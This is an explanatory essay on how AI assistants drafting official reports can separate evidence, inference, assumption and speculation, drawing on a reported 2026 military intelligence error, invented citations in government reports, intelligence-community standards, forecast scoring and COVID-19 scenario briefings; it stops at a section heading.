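# How AI assistants should mark speculation when drafting for authoritative institutions

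## What changes when an institution presents what a model drafted?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use language models to produce text on request. Officials in ministries, armed forces and public agencies use them to draft reports, briefings and scenario papers, which the institution then issues under its own name. Most of these documents contain some speculation, meaning claims that are possible but have little or no evidence for or against them. Speculation belongs in official writing because governments also need to plan for dangers that haven't been proven. But a guess and a finding can look exactly alike on the page, and a language model writes both with the same fluency. Marking speculation means wording and arranging a draft so that readers can tell the two apart.

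In spring 2026, an intelligence report containing an unmarked error circulated across the US military during the war with Iran, according to Lillis and Cohen's CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). In the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was wrongly described as carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. CNN's account comes from four unnamed people.

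The error began when an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest (its cargo list). Schuler (2026) relays in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and produced the false conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which went out to the rest of the military.

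In the CNN passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), all four sources said that the military made plans to intercept the vessel. Two of them described armed personnel preparing to board, and one of those two, along with another source, said that military planes were already in the air. Officials looked harder at the report only just before the planned operation. They found that the analyst had produced it with AI's help and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called off the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

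That last remark is one person's guess about what China would have done, and the rest of the account also has gaps. CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying. It also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to Feng (2026), *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*. The Pentagon gave CNN no comment. The report itself remains unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether it included any caveats.

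Still, the support for the claim about the cargo did not improve between the chat window and the finished report; only the claim's presentation did. Schuler suggests that the familiar format "apparently" made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product, and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* likewise describes a report "formatted like any other" that commanders treated as accurate. These are journalists' inferences about why people believed the report, but an older theory of organisations explains why they are plausible.

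### Uncertainty absorption

James March and Herbert Simon named the mechanism "uncertainty absorption" in *Organizations* (1958), a founding work on how firms and bureaucracies make decisions. Uncertainty absorption happens when someone draws inferences from evidence and passes on the inferences without the evidence. For example, a field officer summarizes forty intercepts in a paragraph, and a desk officer then summarizes six such paragraphs in a sentence. Each summary leaves out the material it was based on, along with the doubts about that material.

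March and Simon did not regard this as a malfunction. No minister can read forty intercepts on every subject, and an organisation in which everybody re-examined everything would never act. But they were clear that a person who receives only the conclusion can hardly judge whether it is correct. The recipient can check whether it is internally consistent and fits with other messages, but beyond that has to trust the people who did the editing. Without the evidence, the recipient weighs the source's reputation and known biases instead.

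An institution that puts its name on a document asks readers to trust it, and they mostly do. This is usually sensible, because an agency has staff who know the subject, has procedures for review, and suffers when it gets things wrong. But readers cannot see which of the agency's staff wrote a given paragraph, or whether a person wrote it at all. Readers of official papers also tend to have powers that readers of chat transcripts lack, such as the power to move ships, set budgets or close schools.

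These problems predate AI. In 1993 the United States, relying on human analysts, accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical-weapons ingredients to Iran. An inspection in the Saudi port of Dammam found none on board. So it is fair to ask what a language model adds to the problem.

One change is where uncertainty is first absorbed. In March and Simon's account, the person at the bottom of the chain has handled the evidence and knows which sentence was a stretch, so a sceptical superior can call and ask. When a chatbot draws the conclusion from the evidence, the doubts may be gone before anyone has considered them. The analyst in the ship case could presumably have opened the manifest data and retraced the reasoning, but the procedure didn't require it, and a superior who called would have reached someone who had also received only a conclusion.

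People who work with chatbots also seem to check less. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes Wharton research in which users of language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on the model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". These users knew they were dealing with an AI. An official reading a finished intelligence report may not know that a model drafted it, though the Wharton research did not study such readers.

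People used to share a hunch in a hallway conversation or a rough note, where colleagues could tell it was a hunch. Turning it into a formatted report took hours, during which somebody might ask where it came from. A model does the formatting in seconds, which leaves less time for anyone to ask. Rewriting can also remove whatever hedges the first version had.

The safeguards worked in that officials looked again and the ship sailed on, which is some evidence that institutional review catches errors. But this is weak comfort, because aircraft were already in the air when they looked. Schuler, again relaying CNN, describes a military and intelligence community in which different organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened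 before, though nobody has said publicly how often.

### Ordinary paperwork

An armed boarding is an extreme case, and most official drafting with AI is more routine. Congress requires the US Department of Defense to deliver hundreds of reports a year, and officials have begun using AI to write them. According to Ars Technica's *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress*, the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, held this up as a model use at an event in Washington on June 12, 2026. He described loading "all the papers" into the system and getting a draft in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. In April another official, Jacob Glassman, told a conference that he had instructed a short-staffed team to use GenAI.mil, the department's in-house AI platform, for a report he did not identify. He said the team told him a week later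 that it was the best report they had written in five years.

Institutions are understandably tempted to have models draft their reports, and surely no one would miss doing some of that work. The Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, counted just over 500 mandated reports in 2000 and more than 1,400 in 2020. The Pentagon can take three to six months just to work out which reports a new defence law requires and who should write them.

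Michael's numbers come from a speech and are best read as an illustration, not a measurement. Some of the missing 195 hours went to assembling and formatting, but others presumably went to reading the papers and arguing with colleagues about what a figure could support. Through that work, a drafter learns which sentences rest on a source and which were added because the paragraph seemed to need them. Without it, the department may send Congress a report in which nobody knows which sentences have a source.

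Ars Technica could not establish what process the Pentagon has for checking these drafts. Legislators use the reports to oversee military spending, and a paragraph on the state of a procurement program gives them less reason to double-check than the officers in the ship case had when considering an operation against a foreign vessel. A mild overstatement in such a paragraph can stay in the record for years and be used as a source for the next report.

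### A different fault: invented citations

Public discussion of AI in official documents has mostly concerned references to works that do not exist. Tech Policy Press' *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* describes three cases. Outside researchers found AI-generated or otherwise erroneous references in threat reports by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency; by one count, 26 of the 492 footnotes in a single report were incorrect. South Africa's government withdrew its draft national AI policy after journalists found that at least six of its 67 academic citations were fabricated. The US government's *Make America Healthy Again* (MAHA) report on children's health, issued in May 2025, cited studies that did not exist.

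Invented citations and unmarked speculation both misrepresent the evidence, but unmarked speculation is harder to catch. Anyone can expose an invented citation by looking up the work. Speculation stated as fact may have no citation, or may cite a real source that supports only part of the claim. By CNN's account, the ship report was a case of unmarked speculation in which the manifest and the signals intelligence existed, but the inference from them about the cargo failed. A program that checked every reference in that report could have passed it.

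The repairs to the MAHA report show the two faults separating. Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report*, compared the first version with the corrected one. At least seven citations had problems: four gave titles of papers that do not exist, and three misdescribed real ones. (The White House spoke of "formatting issues" and would not say whether AI was involved, but some of the web addresses contained "oaicite", a string that ChatGPT users have reported in its output.)

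The original report cited a fake paper for the claim that roughly 20 to 25% of adolescents reported anxiety symptoms and 15 to 20% reported depressive ones. The corrected report cites a real survey analysis with figures of 21% and 17%, so the claim was about right even though its source was fake. The original also cited a fake paper for the claim that doctors overprescribe in "an estimated 25-40%" of mild asthma cases. The lung specialist listed as that paper's first author called this an "overgeneralization" of his research. The corrected report omits the numbers and mentions only "evidence of overprescription" of one class of drug, oral corticosteroids. It also replaces the claim that advertising for antidepressants led parents to make inappropriate requests with a statement that advertising "is believed to" encourage the use of such drugs.

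In the asthma and advertising cases, the false reference was attached to a claim stronger than the one the department kept in the corrected version. Removing the reference exposed the stronger claim. If the drafters had left those sentences without a footnote, a citation check would have found nothing wrong with them. Better tools for verifying references are worth having, but they will not fix overstated claims.

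### An invented request, and the terms it calls for

In an invented example, an official in the energy ministry of a country that imports most of its gas asks an AI assistant for a paper on a two-week interruption of gas imports, with "the ten most likely consequences". The official supplies the ministry's storage statistics and a review of a five-day interruption some years earlier. The paper will go to the cabinet under the ministry's name.

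Any competent answer will mix several sorts of statement. The *claim status* of a statement is its place among the four in this table.

| Claim status | Definition | Example from the ministry's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | What a source the reader could check reports or shows | The storage statistics put stocks on November 1 at 30 days of average winter demand. |
| Inference | A conclusion that the writer draws from evidence by reasoning the writer can state | Stocks could cover a two-week gap, because they exceed 14 days of demand and the statistics show that operators can withdraw gas fast enough. |
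| Assumption | Something the writer takes as true so that the analysis can proceed | The interruption starts in January, and neighbouring countries go on exporting electricity. |
| Speculation | A claim that is possible but has little or no evidence for or against it | Some fertiliser plants that shut down would never reopen. |

A claim's status is different from its truth. The speculation that the fertiliser plants will stay shut may well turn out to be right, and the inference about stocks may fail because a valve freezes. New evidence can also change a claim's status when nothing in the world has changed. If somebody in the ministry finds a record of what happened to such plants after the earlier interruption, the speculation about them can become an inference, and the draft should then show the reasoning.

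How a reader should respond to a claim depends on its status. If it is an inference, the reader can retrace the reasoning and look for the weak step. If it is speculation, someone needs to gather evidence before anyone acts on it. If it is an assumption, it needs continued checking, because the analysis built on it fails if the assumption does. The claim about the Chinese ship's cargo was either a bad inference or a speculation, depending on what the manifest data contained. Officers who saw it stated as fact in a standard report had no quick way to know which.

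Two further terms describe what kind of thing the ministry's paper is. A *scenario* is a description of what could follow if stated conditions held, with no claim that they will hold. A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen, with a stated or implied probability. "If imports stopped for two weeks in January, industry would probably face rationing before households did" belongs in a scenario. "There is a one-in-ten chance that imports stop this winter" is a forecast. The official's request runs them together. A paper on an interruption is a scenario, but "most likely" asks for a ranking by probability, and "ten" fixes the number of consequences before anyone has seen how many the storage statistics and the old review can support. An obliging assistant will find ten. (A numbered list also makes its weaker items look firmer than they are.)

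A *hedge* is wording that expresses a claim with less certainty, such as "may", "probably" or "it is possible that". A hedge does not indicate the claim's status. "Stocks may run low in the third week" and "plants may never reopen" contain the same hedge, but the storage statistics bear directly on stocks, while neither document bears on the plants. A cabinet member who reads only "may" in both places cannot tell which claim the documents address.

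### Scoring a forecast

When a writer gives probabilities, readers can check them afterwards. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often such claims prove true. If a ministry gives a hundred different claims a probability of 0.7 and about seventy prove true, it is well calibrated at that level. A single claim cannot show this, because if a claim given a probability of 0.7 proves false, the writer may have been wrong or unlucky.

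The usual way to score individual forecasts is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau who proposed it in 1950. In the form now common for yes-or-no events, with p for the stated probability and an outcome of 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, it is

(p − outcome)²

and lower is better. A forecast of 0.9 for an event that fails to happen costs (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. A forecast of 0.6 for the same event costs 0.36, less than half as much. When the event does happen, the bolder forecast wins, with a cost of 0.01 against 0.16. Somebody who always answers 0.5 pays 0.25 every time and never tells anyone anything.

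Squaring the error has a useful consequence. Suppose that events of some type really happen with frequency q. A writer who always states p for them will pay, on average,

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term depends only on the events, so the writer can reduce only the first, which is smallest when p equals q. The best policy is therefore to state the probability one believes. If such events happen 60% of the time, a writer who says 0.9 gets an average penalty of 0.33, and one who says 0.6 gets 0.24. Of the two answers, 0.9 is better only if the true frequency is above 75%.

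The score treats overstatement and understatement alike. When the true frequency is 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 receives the same penalty on average as a forecast of 0.5. An institution may weigh the two errors differently, because boarding a harmless ship and letting a real weapons shipment through have different consequences. That is a reason to adjust how high the probability must be before the institution acts, but not to misstate the probability.

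The score has a more serious limitation for the ministry's paper, because it requires both a probability and an outcome. The word "may" doesn't give a probability. And if the imports never stop, there will be no outcomes to compare with the probabilities of the ten consequences, however confidently the paper ranked them. The cabinet will have to judge those claims by what the draft says about their basis.

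## How should a draft separate evidence from speculation?

US intelligence agencies have had written rules for separating evidence from speculation since 2007. The rules followed the agencies' joint estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction in October 2002, which was wrong. The agencies had expressed confidence without explaining its basis. According to the National Intelligence University, that estimate and the attacks of September 11, 2001 prompted Congress to pass a law in 2004 that requires evaluations of analysts' work, including how they express uncertainty. The agencies then wrote the requirement into Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203).

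The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, issued the current *Analytic Standards* in 2015 and has made small amendments since. Analysts must describe their sources and whatever affects how far to trust them, such as a source's age, access, motives and possible bias, or the chance of deception by an adversary. ODNI also encourages a short summary explaining which sources matter most to the main conclusions.

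Analysts must also "clearly distinguish" the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. ODNI defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument", and judgements as conclusions based on information, analysis and assumptions. When an argument depends on an assumption, or an assumption fills an important gap in the information, the analyst has to state it and should explain how the judgement would change if the assumption proved wrong.

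ODNI's "information" corresponds roughly to evidence and its "judgements" to inference, but it has no separate category for speculation. A conclusion from forty intercepts and a conclusion from one ambiguous phone call are both judgements. Readers distinguish them by the analyst's statements about likelihood, for which ICD 203 has a fixed set of terms, and about confidence in the basis for the judgement. That may be enough for analysts who know when they are guessing. But a language model can't be relied on to identify its own guesses, so its draft needs a separate category for speculation.

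A draft can include speculation while keeping it separate from the evidence. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to lower the risk of being wrong, and asks them to imagine possible futures so that fewer events surprise them.

ICD 203 binds intelligence agencies, not energy ministries. But experts comparing practice in government, business and universities agreed at a February 2020 meeting that its underlying concepts apply in both the public and private sectors (*Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards Conference*, 2020). This is practitioners' opinion, and they did not test whether the standards improve decisions. The ship case suggests how they might. If the ship report had put the manifest data in one sentence and the conclusion about the cargo in another, an officer could at least have asked how the analyst got from one to the other.

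### Four steps for a drafting model

ICD 203 describes what a finished product should look like and leaves the method to analysts' training. A drafting model can aim for the same result in four steps.

1. Split the draft into claims. A claim is a statement that could be true or false on its own, and one sentence often holds several. "Ample stocks will protect households" holds at least two: that the stocks are large enough, and that households will get the gas.
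2. Find each claim's basis. The model looks in the supplied documents for a passage that reports the claim, or for facts from which the claim follows, and notes anything that weakens the source. A claim that comes only from the model's training has no basis yet, because the reader has nothing to check.
3. Assign the status. The model tries evidence first, then inference, then assumption. A claim that fits none of them is speculation.
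4. Word the claim so that its status shows in the sentence itself. For evidence, the sentence names the source ("the storage statistics put ..."). For an inference, it gives the reason ("because ..."). An assumption can begin with "this paper assumes", and speculation should come with the gap in the sources ("neither document covers ...").

A model will probably go wrong most often when it looks for a basis for its claims. If it has to justify a sentence after writing it, it can usually produce a plausible reason, whether or not the source supports the sentence. Asking for the exact passage helps because an official can then read it. Collecting the passages before drafting helps more because the model can then fit its claims to the sources.

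A conclusion also can't be more certain than the claims it depends on. It has to mention any assumption used in the reasoning, and if it depends on speculation, it is speculation too, however sound the other steps are. This is easy to lose track of in a long paper, where a guess on page two can become a premise on page nine.

An assumption and a speculation can have the same wording. "Neighbouring countries will go on exporting electricity" is an assumption if the paper's conclusions depend on it, and speculation if it only describes something that might happen. The model can tell which it is by checking whether any conclusion would have to change if the sentence were deleted.

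Evidence can be wrong, so a draft should attribute it to its source. Writing "according to the statistics, stocks are at 30 days" instead of "stocks are at 30 days" allows for a mistake in the statistics.

### Where the reader sees the status

A draft can mark a claim as evidence or speculation in several places, and each has a drawback. The drawbacks in this table come from reasoning about how people use official papers and have not been measured.

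| Way of showing status | In the ministry's paper | Cost to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sections | "What the statistics show", then "What might follow" | The reader has to turn back to connect a conclusion with its evidence, and a sentence quoted alone loses its status. |
| Wording in the sentence | "Some plants might stay shut, though neither document covers this." | Sentences get longer, and the reader cannot pick out all the speculation at a glance. |
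| Labels | "Some plants would stay shut (speculation)." | The reader has to learn what the labels mean, and may stop noticing them after a page or two. |
| Table of claims and sources | One row for each claim, with its status and the page that supports it | It is a second document to read, and busy readers will skip it. |

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has long used confidence labels. In *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC*, Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues quote a typical sentence, about the benefits of certain planning methods, that ends in "(high confidence)". The label is compact and easy to search for. But it describes how sure the authors are, and a reader can't tell from it whether they observed the benefits or inferred them.

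The best default for official drafts is to mark speculation in the wording of the sentence itself, because officials copy sentences from one paper into the next. When they do, they leave the heading behind and can easily trim a bracketed label. A table of claims and sources is also worth making, mainly for the colleague who checks the draft, and it can be limited to the claims on which the decision depends.

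### One paragraph, before and after

Suppose that the energy ministry's assistant produces this paragraph for the cabinet paper:

> The country has 30 days of gas in storage, so a two-week interruption in January will not affect households. As in the last interruption, industry will face cuts first. Fertiliser plants will shut down and some will never reopen, which will push up food prices. Electricity imports will make up for any shortfall in gas-fired power.

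Six of the paragraph's eight claims use an unqualified "will". The results below come from checking the claims against the ministry's two documents (the storage statistics and the review of the earlier interruption).

| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The country has 30 days of gas in storage. | The statistics give this figure for November 1, in days of average winter demand. | Evidence, though old by January |
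| A two-week interruption will not affect households. | Stocks exceed 14 days of demand and operators can withdraw gas fast enough, provided that enough is left in January. | Inference that depends on an unstated assumption |
| Industry faced cuts first last time. | The review reports it. | Evidence |
| Industry will face cuts first again. | The earlier case, if the network operator's rules are the same. | Inference |
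| Fertiliser plants will shut down. | They use gas as a raw material, so they stop when they lose it. | Inference |
| Some plants will never reopen. | None. | Speculation |
| Food prices will rise. | Only the claim that plants stay shut. | Speculation |
| Electricity imports will make up for any shortfall. | None, but the conclusion about stocks needs it. | Assumption |

The model can then rewrite the paragraph:

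> This paper assumes that imports stop for two weeks in January and that neighbouring countries go on exporting electricity. If those exports stopped, power stations would burn more gas and stocks would fall faster. According to the storage statistics, stocks on November 1 equalled 30 days of average winter demand. Stocks could cover the interruption if 14 days' worth is left when it begins and the weather is no colder than average, because the statistics show that operators can withdraw gas fast enough. According to the ministry's review, the network operator cut supplies to industry before households in the earlier five-day interruption. If its rules have not changed, it would do so again. Fertiliser plants that lost their supply would stop producing, because gas is their raw material. Neither document covers whether they would restart, so the idea that some would stay shut is speculation.

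The new paragraph opens with two assumptions, followed by an inference about what happens if the second is false. The stock figure and the account of the earlier interruption are evidence. The sentences about covering the gap, who faces cuts and plants stopping are inferences, and the first two now state the assumptions they need. The last sentence combines a fact about the documents with a speculation. The new paragraph omits the claim about food prices because only the speculation supported it.

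The most useful change is to the claim about households. The country will draw on its thirty days of gas between November 1 and January, so less will be left by then. To cover a two-week gap in imports at average demand, the ministry can use at most 16 days' worth before imports stop. If January is cold and demand is 25% above average, the gap would take 17.5 days' worth instead of 14, so the ministry could use less beforehand. Officials can see from the second draft which number to watch, whereas the cabinet had no reason to ask about any of this after reading the first.

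It is also more than twice as long, and cabinet papers have to be short. An official who needs to cut should usually start with the claims with the least evidence. But if permanent closures would do enough damage, the cabinet may want to know about the possibility even though nobody has evidence on it, and marking it as speculation is then worth the extra words.

### Scenarios and the word "if"

The revised paragraph is a scenario, so everything in it depends on imports stopping. Conditional wording reminds readers of this. In "If imports stop for two weeks, then industry will face cuts", the "if" part is an assumption, and the "then" part can be an inference or a speculation. The draft therefore needs to show which it is, as well as label the whole paragraph as a scenario.

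Losing the condition can change a number a great deal. Suppose that the chance of an interruption this winter is 10%, and that the chance of cuts to industry if one happens is 80%. The chance of both is then

0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

or 8%. If a summary keeps "an 80% chance of cuts to industry" and drops the "if", its readers will overestimate the risk tenfold (supposing that nothing else would cause cuts). Consistent use of "would" is a cheap protection, because each "would" reminds the reader that there is a condition somewhere. Once the draft slips into "will", the scenario reads as a forecast.

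The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, June 2026) shows how hard it is to keep evidence separate from speculation throughout a long document. The report presents five scenarios for the future of artificial intelligence. Its foreword warns that they are "not predictions", and estimates of likelihood are outside the report's scope.

The way the scenarios were made explains why. For the original set, made in 2023, the office chose five major uncertainties and defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. It removed implausible combinations until 13 were left, and experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. The 2026 set keeps most of this framework and adds a sixth uncertainty. Scenarios chosen for variety are not necessarily the most likely ones. The office also says that the scenarios are not mutually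 exclusive and that the real future will include elements of each, so probabilities for the five would not have to sum to one.

The scenarios themselves, however, are written without the conditional. "Slow Burn" includes the sentence "A market correction in 2028 created a temporary drag on economic growth". The evidence behind the scenarios is in an annex. The summary of key findings contains real forecasts, such as that AI capabilities "will continue to increase". A reader who saw one of these sentences elsewhere would need the original to know whether it came from a scenario or a forecast. The Government Office for Science repeats on the opening pages of the PDF that the document is not a statement of government policy, but this only clarifies whose view it is, without indicating what evidence supports it.

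The flat style is useful because policy teams are supposed to enter the scenario and ask, in the office's words, "if the world looked like this, what would it mean for my area?" That is difficult if every sentence has a "would" or "might" in it. A drafting model can compromise by repeating "in this scenario" in any passage that someone might quote on its own, as in "In this scenario, a market correction in 2028 ..."

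### Should a scenario carry a probability?

Climate researchers have argued since 2001 about how to separate evidence from speculation. In 2000, the IPCC published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions in the 21st century, built with six computer models. According to *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004), the team that wrote the scenarios held that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of them.

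The climate scientist Stephen Schneider was among those who wanted probabilities, or at least an indication of which scenarios were most likely, according to the later history by Lempert and colleagues. The argument for this is that policymakers need some idea of the odds to decide how much to spend on a danger. If the experts won't estimate the odds, policymakers will do it themselves, knowing less and being more influenced by politics.

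Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), two of the scientists behind the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing the most likely one. Emissions depend on technologies nobody has invented yet and on choices people make partly in response to the scenarios. Estimating the probability of a high-emissions future would therefore involve guessing how readers will respond to the estimate.

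Lempert and colleagues develop this position in their 2004 essay. Nakicenovic is one of its four authors, so it is not a neutral account. Its central idea is *deep uncertainty*, in which decision-makers don't know or can't agree on how the system works, how probable the inputs are, or how to value the results. Under deep uncertainty, they warn, people tend to treat any probability distribution as a true measure of what will happen, and to believe the experts whose numbers suit their own values. Lempert and colleagues accept probabilities for physical quantities that scientists can estimate from data, such as how much the planet warms for a given rise in carbon dioxide, but find them less convincing for the social and economic forces that drive emissions. The ministry could make the same distinction. It can estimate the chance of a cold January from weather records, but it has no comparable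 record for estimating whether a foreign government will close a pipeline.

They also propose that the analyst work out how likely an event would have to be to change the decision, instead of estimating how likely it is. Suppose a standby gas contract costs the ministry 20 million a year and would prevent losses of 400 million if imports stopped. On average, the contract pays for itself if the yearly chance of an interruption is above 20/400, or 5%. Ministers who disagree about whether the chance is 10% or 30% can still agree to sign, and the analyst never has to present a guess about a foreign government as an estimate.

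Later events gave Schneider's side some support. By 2020 many researchers and commentators were treating RCP8.5, a very high emissions scenario, as "business as usual", meaning what would happen if governments did nothing new. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, asked people to stop presenting this worst case as the most likely outcome, and argued that more realistic baselines would lead to better policy. Leaving out probabilities had not stopped readers from assuming one for this scenario, and they assumed one that was too high. Critics answered that a single set of best-estimate probabilities could give decision-makers a false sense of certainty, an old objection that is still reasonable.

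The name "business as usual" probably added to the confusion because it sounds like a forecast. The IPCC itself had used the phrase for the high-emissions scenario in its first report in 1990. A drafting model should avoid calling a scenario "the baseline" or "the expected case" unless somebody has shown that it is.

Neither side's evidence settles whether scenarios in general should have probabilities, but a draft can still explain why it uses a particular scenario, for instance because it is severe or typical. It can give a probability where there are data for one, and a threshold like the 5% above where there are not. If it gives no likelihood, it should say so next to the scenario's main result, because readers may otherwise treat the scenario as the expected future.

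### A scenario at a press conference

On October 31, 2020, Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced a second national lockdown for England to slow the spread of COVID-19. Before he spoke, his chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, and the chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, presented a set of charts. One showed four curves of daily deaths in England over the winter, from four academic modelling groups. The highest peaked at about 4,000 a day. In the UK government's *Slides to accompany coronavirus press conference* (2020), this chart has more warnings than most official charts. Its subtitle notes that the curves assume "no changes in policy or behaviour", and another line reads "THESE ARE SCENARIOS - NOT PREDICTIONS OR FORECASTS".

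Johnson then said that the models "now suggest that unless we act we could see deaths" running at several thousand a day, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020). He kept the condition and the hedge, but the word "now" was misleading. The groups had run these models between October 9 and 19 to help the government plan for a bad winter, as SPI-M-O, the official modelling committee, explained in *Long term winter scenarios preparatory working analysis* (2020). The groups assumed that each infected person would initially infect 1.3 to 1.5 others, that transmission would then rise by about 10% over the winter, and that the government would add nothing to the measures of early October, which left out the system of local restrictions it introduced in the middle of the month.

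By November 1, the highest curve was already far too high. Howdon and Heneghan (2020), in *SAGE models overestimation of deaths*, lacked the raw data, so they used software to read the values off the chart. For that date, the highest curve gave about 1,000 deaths, when the actual average was just over 200. The other three gave roughly 486, 266 and 234. Calling the curve a scenario doesn't excuse a fivefold gap. SPI-M-O notes that infections that have already happened largely determine the next three weeks, so the new local restrictions can probably explain only a little of the gap.

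The government had better grounds for acting. Three days after the briefing, Vallance and Whitty gave evidence to MPs, published in the Science and Technology Committee's *UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks* (2020). Vallance said the curves were a couple of weeks old and did not represent a consensus. He put more weight on the modellers' joint six-week projections, in which deaths would match the spring peak around mid-December if nothing changed. Whitty said much of his advice did not depend on significant forward modelling. He pointed to the number of COVID-19 patients in English hospitals, which had risen from 536 on September 7 to more than 2,500 in early October and more than 10,000 by the day he spoke.

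The hospital counts were evidence. The six-week projections were inferences that relied fairly little on assumptions. The winter curves, which included the most alarming number, relied heavily on assumptions and had the weakest basis of the three. Yet the committee's chair remarked on how much interest they had attracted.

The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, objected to the missing documentation, not to showing a scenario. *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic* notes that the government published the sources for the slides three days after the slides. The regulator also found that the government had not openly shared the data and assumptions behind the "reasonable worst-case scenario" that Johnson mentioned. Its head, Humpherson, wrote to Vallance about the "potential to confuse the public". In *Transparency of data related to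 COVID-19*, Humpherson told him that when ministers refer to a model in public, the government should publish its outputs, methods and key assumptions at the same time.

Vallance replied the next day that he agreed about timely publication (*Transparency of data and information related to COVID-19*, 2020). In the House of Lords, the health minister Lord Bethell called the regulator's points "perfectly reasonable" but rejected a colleague's suggestion that the modelling was political or erroneous (Hansard, *Covid-19*, 2020).

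A caption could have supplied much of what the regulator wanted. Reaction's *What's all the fuss about?* gives the peaks of the three lower curves as 2,700, 2,000 and 1,900 deaths a day. With those figures, the caption could have read: "If the government added no restrictions and the virus kept spreading as it did in early October, but a little faster in winter, daily deaths in England would peak at between 1,900 and about 4,000. Four groups modelled this in mid-October to plan for a bad winter. For the next six weeks, use the projections on the following slides."

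## How strongly should each claim be hedged, and in what words?

A draft can show the basis of every claim without showing how likely each claim is to be true. A cabinet member who reads in the energy ministry's revised paragraph that stocks "could cover the interruption" might well ask how likely it is that they won't. Writers usually answer such questions with a hedge like "probably" or "may", but people read the same hedge in very different ways.

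### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951, the US intelligence agencies jointly estimated that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, as Sherman Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), a senior State Department official asked him what odds the agencies had in mind. Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the wording, said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was taken aback because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds.

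Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. The lowest answer was 20% and the highest was 80%. It worried him less that the readers had misunderstood than that the people who had worked over the sentence together had never agreed on anything except its words. (The attack never came, but a single outcome can't show which of them had the best estimate.)

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix this with a table. They began with 11 phrases and gave each its own odds, then gave up because neither the evidence nor the readers could support such fine distinctions. Their second attempt started from the numbers and had five bands:

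| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

They kept "possible" out of the table. Kent wanted analysts to save the word for important events whose odds they could not estimate, and never to modify it with an adjective, because phrases like "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility" suggest odds without committing the writer to any.

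Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought that fixed definitions gave language a false precision. He disagreed, but he granted that many readers are poets too and might miss the precise meaning of a carefully chosen "probable". Later experiments have confirmed that readers often do miss it.

### Why "may" and "could" carry so little information

Kent's article appeared alongside Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, which asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officials what odds they attached to common expressions. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of answers fell within 10 percentage points of the most common one. There was a consensus on "probably", which 90% of analysts put close to 75%, but not on "might", "could" or "possibly".

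"May" just passed, at 50%. Wark recorded one number per answer and averaged any range, so an analyst who thought "may" covered everything from 10% to 90% was recorded as answering 50%. The result therefore doesn't mean that analysts took "may" to mean an even chance.

Taken literally, "may" rules out only the impossible. "Some plants may never reopen" is true whether the chance is 2% or 90%, and no later event can prove the writer wrong. Kent noticed that "could" is also ambiguous in another way, because it can describe a capability. "The exporting country could halve its deliveries" might mean that the country is physically able to do so or that there is a real chance it will.

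Vague words also help writers who want to persuade. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, ran two experiments in which people passed on numerical estimates. In one, academics wrote to government policymakers. The study found that senders used language strategically to sway recipients.

A draft need not hedge every claim with a number. A sentence like "according to the storage statistics, stocks on November 1 equalled 30 days of average demand" needs no hedge. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) allows climate scientists to state a finding as plain fact where the evidence is overwhelming. If the model puts "may" in every sentence to be safe, readers can't tell which claims are in doubt.

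### Three official scales

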